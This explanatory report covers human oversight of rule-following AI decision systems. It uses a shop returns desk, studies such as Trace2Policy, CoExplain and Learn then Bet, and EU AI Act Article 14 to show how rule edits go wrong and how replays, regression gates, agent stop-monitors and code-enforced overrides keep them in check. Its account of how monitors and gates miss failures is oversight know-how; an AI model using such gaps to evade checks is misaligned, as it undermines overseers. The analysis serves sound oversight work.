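Someone who can predict a system's decisions may still not notice when one is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with a pricing formula that added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the price.

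The third and fourth experiments suggest that this happened because people who were busy reading the formula probably paid less attention to the apartment. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimate of each price before the formula was shown, and those who then saw it corrected the error about as well as those who did not. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

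These results come from members of the public using one pricing formula, so they may not apply to a lawyer reading contract rules. But the same thing could easily happen at the returns desk. A reviewer who reads "If the item arrived damaged, replace it" beside a customer's message may check that the customer mentions damage and overlook that he dropped the plate himself.

People's stated confidence in a formula was also an unreliable guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula reported slightly more confidence in its prices than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula, but they followed its prices no more closely. The difference in confidence did not clearly reappear when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices.

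Transparency did help the researchers themselves. They could see that the formula gave each additional bathroom a high value, so they invented apartments with too many bathrooms to make it fail. Readable rules may therefore be more useful for finding cases that break them than for reviewing decisions one by one.

Kovács and colleagues found one fault in RuleChef, their system for court decisions, by inspecting its rules. The rule for quantities also matched case numbers, but they couldn't see this from its results on the development data, where it had matched only two items, both correctly. RuleChef already discounts precision scores based on very few matches, but a discount shows only that a score is uncertain. A person who reads the rule and knows what a case number looks like can tell what is wrong with it.

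### What edits do to other cases

People who correct a system see only some of its decisions. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes how a user of EluciDebug, which sorts messages, chooses which errors to correct and continues until she is happy with the results. She judges those results by the messages she has opened. Kulesza and colleagues warn that users' corrections can make predictions worse, so they want each one to be easy to undo.

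CoExplain shows how large this hidden drawback can be. Chen and colleagues tested the edited systems on new cases, some resembling the data behind the guideline that participants had studied and others resembling the original AI's training data.

| | Could only read | Edited by hand | Edited with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases like the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
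| Accuracy on cases like the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The edits did roughly what participants wanted, bringing the AI closer to the guideline. Its accuracy on those cases rose by about 22 points when people edited by hand, but results varied so much between tasks that the overall effect of the groups was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the original kind of case fell by 19 points, a loss participants had little reason to expect because they had not studied that data. They could predict most of their AI's decisions, but about four in ten of those it made on those cases were wrong.

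The AI's suggestions recovered about half of the lost accuracy and roughly halved the editing time. Some of the time saved may have another cause, since the people who edited by hand seem to have been in an earlier design study, where they also had to think aloud. Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, perhaps because the suggestions were good or because people deferred to them. One participant let the AI restructure her rules because she assumed its version would be better. Another was confused when the AI swapped the order of age and cholesterol.

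Experienced staff can also misjudge an edit. At the logistics company that used Trace2Policy to review disputes over damaged parcels, a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a tree of four. Nobody tested the tree against the old rules on a fixed set of cases before adopting it. Zha and colleagues later had five language models apply the tree and compared their average accuracy with earlier results.

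| Instructions | 111 appeals used to refine the rules | 40 other appeals |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 70.3% | – |
| Original rules | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| Refined rules | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Four-rule tree | 66.8% | 67.5% |

On average, the tree did worse than every alternative in the table and worse than approving every appeal, which would have been right for 80 of the 111 appeals (72.1%). Zha and colleagues conclude that even experienced practitioners can't reliably predict which changes will preserve accuracy. One redesign can't show how often practitioners get this wrong. The result also varied by model; Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 71.2% with the tree and 56.7% without rules.

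Four rules are much easier to read than 62, but the tree left more for the model to decide. With the tree, MiniMax M2.5 found only 2 of the 31 appeals that deserved rejection. In a variant that had the model reason step by step, it found 24 of 30 but wrongly rejected 38 of the 80 appeals that deserved approval. Its mistakes went from mostly wrong approvals to mostly wrong rejections. Someone who had read the four rules could not have predicted either result from their wording.

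Smaller edits can also affect seemingly unrelated cases. The first round of corrections to Zha and colleagues' legal rules was meant to stop models from overlooking hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. The corrections also made Opus worse at recognising statements offered for another purpose. Scores from before and after the change show the same problem in two other models.

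| Model | Ordinary hearsay: correct answers out of 19 | Statements offered for another purpose: correct answers out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 → 18 | 13 → 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 → 18 | 13 → 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 → 18 | 11 → 4 |

The corrections worked as intended with all three models but also did the same kind of damage in each. This pattern is mostly hidden in total accuracy, which fell by 3.2 points for Opus but rose by 1.6 for Haiku and 4.6 for Kimi. The similar effects are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a rule set when changing models, because testing one model would have revealed the problem for all three. However, the round included several changes, and the counts do not show whether the models got the same questions wrong.

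### Which edits people make well

People are good at stating facts that a rule leaves out. All three comments that Kovács and colleagues wrote about RuleChef's rules stated such facts. The whole repair took 92 seconds, but the results were uneven. F1 is calculated over all items of the type that each rule looks for.

| Complaint | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity rule matches case numbers such as "1432/03" | 5.7 | 35.6 |
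| The rule for codes misses application numbers that stand alone | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| The rule for initials matches ordinary abbreviations | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Repeated runs differ by about three points, and only the first gain is clearly larger than that. The first comment was an instruction never to match one exact pattern. The second was a request for wider coverage, which is harder to specify because the new pattern has to include all the missing numbers without matching others. One attempt at each isn't enough to show that narrowing a rule is generally easier than widening it.

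The third comment was also accurate, but fixing the fault would probably have made little difference to the score for names. The rule for initials had matched 17 items in the development data and was right about 35% of them, so even a perfect repair would have removed only about 11 false matches. By comparison, the rule that finds names after titles such as "Mr" or "Dr" had 69 matches. People can judge from a rule's wording whether it is wrong, but they need to count its matches to predict how much a correction will matter.

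Participants in the design study for CoExplain were similarly confident about which attributes should matter but unsure about exact values. They chose attributes and put them in an order that made sense to them, and most preferred their own logic to a more accurate rule they disagreed with. One said she made less logical choices when she concentrated on accuracy. But they often asked for help with cut-offs. A person may know that high blood pressure is a warning sign without knowing what reading counts as high. In the main study, a pharmacy student accepted the AI's cut-off for maximum heart rate because she was unfamiliar with the numbers.

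They also found it hard to improve the structure of their rules. Several thought a flowchart was incomplete but could not say where it needed another test. After a few rounds of small changes with little improvement, some restructured their rules, and one replaced them altogether after four rounds. The practitioner who replaced Trace2Policy's 62 rules made a similar choice on a larger scale. Starting again removes exceptions whose purpose the editor may not know, though it is tempting when a rule set has become hard to follow.

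If the returns desk manager adds a rule that a torn box does not count as damage to the item, she can be fairly confident of its effect, because she knows what she means and can picture the returns it covers. If she extends the refund period from 30 days to 45, she can predict that more customers will get refunds, but she has to count past returns to know how many. If she replaces the list with four broad principles, the executing model will have to decide many cases that the principles don't settle, and she won't know the outcomes until she runs it.

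## What checks make a manual edit dependable?

The most useful check on a manual edit is a replay, in which a program runs the old and new rules on the same past cases and lists every decision that differs. People predict the side effects of their edits poorly, and a replay shows them many of these before the edit affects anyone. A replay covers only situations that appear in the past cases, so an override that must never fail also needs code to enforce it.

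### One edit from proposal to use

The manager's exception for damaged items still leads the returns desk to replace scratched clearance goods that it should refuse. Suppose a language model now applies the rules from a prompt, and staff have recorded the right outcome for 1,300 past returns. The manager sets 300 of these aside and uses the other 1,000 to work on the edit.

She saves the current rules as version 12 and rewrites the final-sale rule for version 13: "If the item is a final-sale purchase and either did not arrive damaged or had damage mentioned in its listing, refuse the return." With each version, she stores her reason for the change, the full prompt, and the name and version of the model that applies the rules.

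She first lists the 14 returns that the edit should change, all clearance items whose only fault was in the listing. She then runs version 12 twice. Six decisions differ between the two runs, so she should expect about that many to change by chance when she runs version 13.

| Returns | Number | Version 12 | Version 13 | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance items with only the listed fault | 12 | Replace | Refuse | Refuse |
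| Clearance items with only the listed fault | 2 | Replace | Replace | Refuse |
| Clearance items with a listed scratch and a new crack | 4 | Replace | Refuse | Replace |
| Unrelated returns | 5 | Mixed | Changed | Mixed |

The accuracy score would rise, but the manager still reads all 21 changed decisions and the two that should have changed and didn't. Four of the changes are regressions caused by her wording, because the listings mentioned damage but not the damage the customers were complaining about. If she can't explain a change, she can delete the rule the model cited and run the case again.

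For version 14 she writes, "If the item is a final-sale purchase and has no damage beyond what its listing described, refuse the return." This gives the right outcome for the four cracked items and for 13 of the 14 on her list. The exception is a dented toaster whose listing mentions only "cosmetic marks", which is a fault in the listing. She wrote version 14 after reading these returns, so they are no longer a fair test of it, and she runs it on the 300 she set aside.

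A replay that shows no change needs checking too. Zha and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 should decide the appeals that their program approved by default. At first, accuracy on their main benchmark hardly changed. They then found that a network setting had blocked every call to Opus, so the program had kept approving those appeals. When they fixed the connection, accuracy fell. A replay should record what produced each decision as well as the decision itself.

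The manager releases version 14 for a tenth of new returns and keeps version 12 ready to restore. She can't learn from past returns whether customers will describe damage differently once they know the rule. Staff should record their own verdict on each return in that tenth before they see the desk's, so that it doesn't sway them.

When the shop replaces the model, she repeats the replay with the same rules. On the same 111 appeals, the refined rules of Zha and colleagues scored 84.5% with GLM-5 and 71.6% with MiniMax M2.5. On 40 other appeals, MiniMax rose to 78.6%, while Opus fell from 79.6% to 68.6%, so a small replay can't reliably rank models. If the desk used a tree of questions, she might have to rebuild it for the new model. Rules with locked wording, as in LEDGER, also need the replay, because a new model can apply the same words to different cases.

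### The gate in Trace2Policy

A regression gate rejects edits automatically. The automated version of Trace2Policy, which Zha and colleagues call Auto-EISR, works on 15 appeals per round. Before an edit goes in, a program checks that the passage the edit refers to appears word for word exactly once. In one run, 11 of 35 first attempts failed this test, and about half of those passed after a retry.

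The gate then reruns the previous round's 15 appeals under the new rules and, if accuracy has dropped by more than 2%, restores the rules from before the round. One appeal in 15 is 6.7 percentage points, so a net loss of one correct decision cancels every edit in the round, including the good ones. Yet a round that broke five decisions and fixed five others would pass. The gate also reruns only the latest batch, so an edit in round six could break the decision on an appeal from round two without triggering a reversal.

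A limit expressed as a percentage becomes looser as the number of cases grows:

| Past cases in the replay | Net losses that a 2% limit allows |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 111 | 2 |
| 993 | 19 |

The manager would do better to count regressions individually and allow none among cases she has marked as serious.

Zha and colleagues compared rules evolved with and without the gate on 139 other appeals. Each figure is an average of three runs.

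| | Opus: approve or reject | Opus: category | Haiku: approve or reject | Haiku: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 80.3% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 46.5% |
| Without the gate | 80.6% | 50.4% | 81.3% | 50.1% |

The gate made no real difference to whether the models approved or rejected appeals correctly, but it made them worse at choosing the category. Zha and colleagues therefore switched it off in what they call the deployed configuration. The gate checked only approvals and rejections, so it probably discarded edits that improved the choice of category whenever the models approved or rejected one fewer appeal correctly in the same round.

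Their appendices are inconsistent about which gate they switched off. In one, they write that the gate used in training is "always on" and that they disabled only a gate at inference, when the finished rules decide new cases. Two others list the regression gate as off in the deployed configuration. The only regression gate they describe compares versions of the rules during refinement. It would have no purpose at inference, when nobody is editing the rules and the right answers to new appeals are not yet known. Most likely, the "deployed" rules evolved without the gate and "always on" is a mistake. The word "deployed" is also misleading, because the system that handled live appeals for 22 days was a Python program that a curator edited by hand.

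These results show that this gate was too crude, but not that replaying edits is unnecessary. Even this gate would have stopped the four-rule tree that a practitioner introduced without comparing it with the old rules.

### How many cases a replay needs

Suppose that an edit causes an error in a share e of all cases. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains no such error is (1 − e)ⁿ. For small values of e, this chance falls to 5% when

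n ≈ ln(20) ÷ e ≈ 3 ÷ e.

| How often the error occurs | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5% |

Zha and colleagues use the same formula and acknowledge that their rounds of 10 to 20 cases may miss rare errors. If the manager finds no errors in her 300 reserved returns, she can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. But in a shop with 50,000 returns a year, a rate just below 1% still means almost 500 wrong decisions a year.

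Random sampling is an inefficient way to test rare but serious cases. Suppose one return in 2,000 is a recalled battery, and an edit makes the desk mishandle a tenth of these. The error then affects one return in 20,000, so the manager would need about 60,000 random returns for a 95% chance of seeing it. If she tested only recalled batteries, she would need about 30. It therefore makes sense to collect serious cases and include them in every replay. If the shop has had only four such returns, staff can write more examples, although these will cover only the wordings they think of.

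Monitoring after release has the same weakness. Trace2Policy is designed to start a new round of edits after five similar errors. The company resolved 3,349 cases in 22 days, or about 150 a day. At that rate, an error that affects one case in 1,000 would take about a month to occur five times. An error involving a recalled battery should trigger a review the first time it occurs.

### Screening many candidates

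Someone who tries many edits will find a few that do well in a replay by luck. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, correct for this in a system that evolves rules for ordering stock. A language model writes each ordering policy as code, and the system replays it on past demand to see how much it would have saved compared with a standard policy. The system then subtracts a margin of error from the average:

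lower bound = average saving − B × √(2 ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ m).

Here m is the number of past demand sequences, B is the largest possible saving or loss on any one of them, N is the maximum number of comparisons in the search, and δ is the accepted risk that at least one estimate is off by more than its margin.

Suppose that B is $100, δ is 5%, and a policy saves $15 on average over 1,000 sequences. With only one comparison, the margin would be about $9. With 25 comparisons, it is about $12, so the lower bound on the average saving is about $3. With 25 comparisons but only 100 sequences, the margin would be $37, which is too large to conclude that the policy saves anything.

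Future demand may differ from past demand, so Huang and colleagues require the lower bound to be not just positive but at least as large as an allowance for this difference. The policy in the example would pass if the allowance were $2 and fail if it were $5. To replace the best policy found so far, a candidate must also beat it by a set minimum plus the allowance. If no policy passes the screen, the system uses a standard policy that the manager has named in advance.

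With high probability, the chosen policy provably has an expected cost no higher than that of the one the manager named. The proof assumes that the estimates are sound and that the future differs from the past by no more than the allowance. Nobody can verify the second assumption beforehand, so the allowance is estimated from historical data. In simulations of 30 products, the evolved policies beat the best of five standard ones for 25 products, lowering costs for those products by an average of 15.9%. The five failures don't contradict the proof, because it compares the chosen policy only with the one the manager named, not with whichever turns out to be best.

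A person's edit could go through the same screen as any other candidate. But the guarantee covers only average cost, and an edit that lowers it could still deny refunds for recalled batteries. The manager would also need to check the edit against her list of serious cases.

### A guarantee that a manual edit can break

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee, for rules that stop a coding agent when it seems likely to fail. Its learned monitor has seven rules built from ten yes-or-no tests for signs such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. At each step, it multiplies the score by about 1.07 if any rule fires and by about 0.77 if none does, and it stops the agent only when the score reaches 100. This would take 73 steps even if a rule fired at every step, and one step where no rule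 fires cancels out about four where one does.

Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded and on the chance of missing one that will fail. In one of their examples, uncertainty about the learned rules contributes 2 percentage points to the limit on wrongly stopping a run. A stopping score of 100 adds 1 point, bringing the limit to 3%, and a stopping score of 20 adds 5, bringing it to 7%. The lower score stops more failing runs but also more that would have succeeded.

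The proofs assume that future successful runs resemble past successful ones, and likewise for failing runs. They also assume that small changes to the training runs would seldom change the monitor's behaviour much. Replacing the agent's model could break the first assumption.

In a test on 120 programming tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 (13.6%) that would have succeeded. With only 22 runs in the second group, the true rate of wrongful stops could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. Stopping runs early saved about 34% of the tokens.

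The guarantee covers rules that come from a fixed learning procedure. If an engineer deletes one of the seven rules because it looks wrong, the guarantee no longer applies to the monitor, even if her edit is an improvement. She would have to measure the monitor's error rates again on new runs.

### Making an override binding

Some overrides must work every time. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle because it can catch fire, the manager wants the desk to refund every one. Code can ensure this in several places, but a sentence in the prompt can't.

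| Arrangement | Example at the returns desk | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs before the model | The program refunds any product number on the recall list and never calls the model. | The number is missing or the list is out of date. |
| Code checks the model's output | If the model refuses a recalled item, the program changes the outcome to a refund. | The same, or the model produces a bad outcome that nobody thought to forbid. |
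| The model only extracts facts | The model identifies the product and its fault, and the program applies every rule. | The model misreads a fact, and the program applies the rules to the wrong fact. |

The program at the logistics company contains examples of the first two arrangements. It approves appeals with a few liability codes before checking any other evidence. When Zha and colleagues let Opus decide the unsettled appeals, the program also overruled some of Opus's rejections if the records described the packaging as intact and contained no hard evidence for a rejection.

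Researchers have used the last arrangement to answer questions about tourism prices. A language model translates a travel agency's pricing policy into Python code. When a customer asks a question, the model extracts the details the code needs, and the code calculates the price. This improved accuracy significantly, though complex questions remained difficult. Because a model wrote the code, someone has to check it against the policy before relying on it.

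For the recalled kettle, running code before the model is the safest choice because the decision depends on a product number that the shop already records. An output check is better for limits on the outcome, such as a rule that staff must approve any refund above $500. Restricting the model to reporting facts makes every rule binding, but only if the shop can write all of its rules in code.

### What share of rules a script can check

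Many written rules are too vague for these checks. "Use UPPER_SNAKE_CASE for constants" is easy to check with a script, but a rule that asks for sound design principles is not. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how many rules are too vague. The study collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects, using the files that programmers write to guide AI coding tools.

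They found 1,540 changes to rules, of which 1,244 were additions or modifications. Three language models and then a person judged whether a simple script could check each rule without false alarms. After the researchers had excluded rules about matters such as the tool's manner of conversation, 281 qualified, so the share is

281 ÷ 1,244 ≈ 23%.

The estimate covers rules that someone had recently added or changed, which may differ from the rest. It is also strict, because it excludes rules that a program could check only by running the software. The share may be different for rules for deciding cases.

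Even rules that a script can check don't always have the intended effect. Cai and colleagues measured how well the projects followed 160 such rules before and after each was added or changed. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. The edits probably helped, although programmers may also have corrected their code for other reasons. More than a quarter of the checks still failed afterwards, and a script that ran before each code change could have caught many of these failures.

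In a survey by the same researchers, 78% of 99 programmers said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, and they typically added a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. These additions make rule files longer and rules more likely to overlap. A prohibition that a script can check may therefore be better placed in a script than in the rule file.

### What European law requires

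Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a human overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
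- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For high-risk AI in regulated products, they will apply from August 2028. The delay did not change the oversight duties, and Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly provided extra time. A system for a shop's returns desk would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would.

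Article 14 requires that people can override or reverse a system's output, but not that they can edit its rules or that their edits work. A bank could meet this requirement with a model whose workings nobody can read, if trained staff had the authority and time to change its decisions. It could fail to meet the requirement, even with readable rules, if its program sent out final rejections before anyone could step in.

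Each of the binding arrangements would help put an overseer's standing instructions into effect, but none would be enough alone. The overseer would also need a way to reverse individual decisions, and a stop button would have to send waiting cases somewhere, such as to a queue for staff. Replay results would help her understand the system's limits by showing which kinds of case it gets wrong.

Overreliance is harder to prevent. A bank might ask its staff to review only the decisions the system marks as uncertain. On the 139 appeals, the logistics program labelled 95 of its decisions "high" confidence, and 23 of those were wrong, as were 13 of the other 44. An overseer who reviewed only those 44 would have missed 23 of the 36 errors, so she would also need to review a random sample of the confident decisions.
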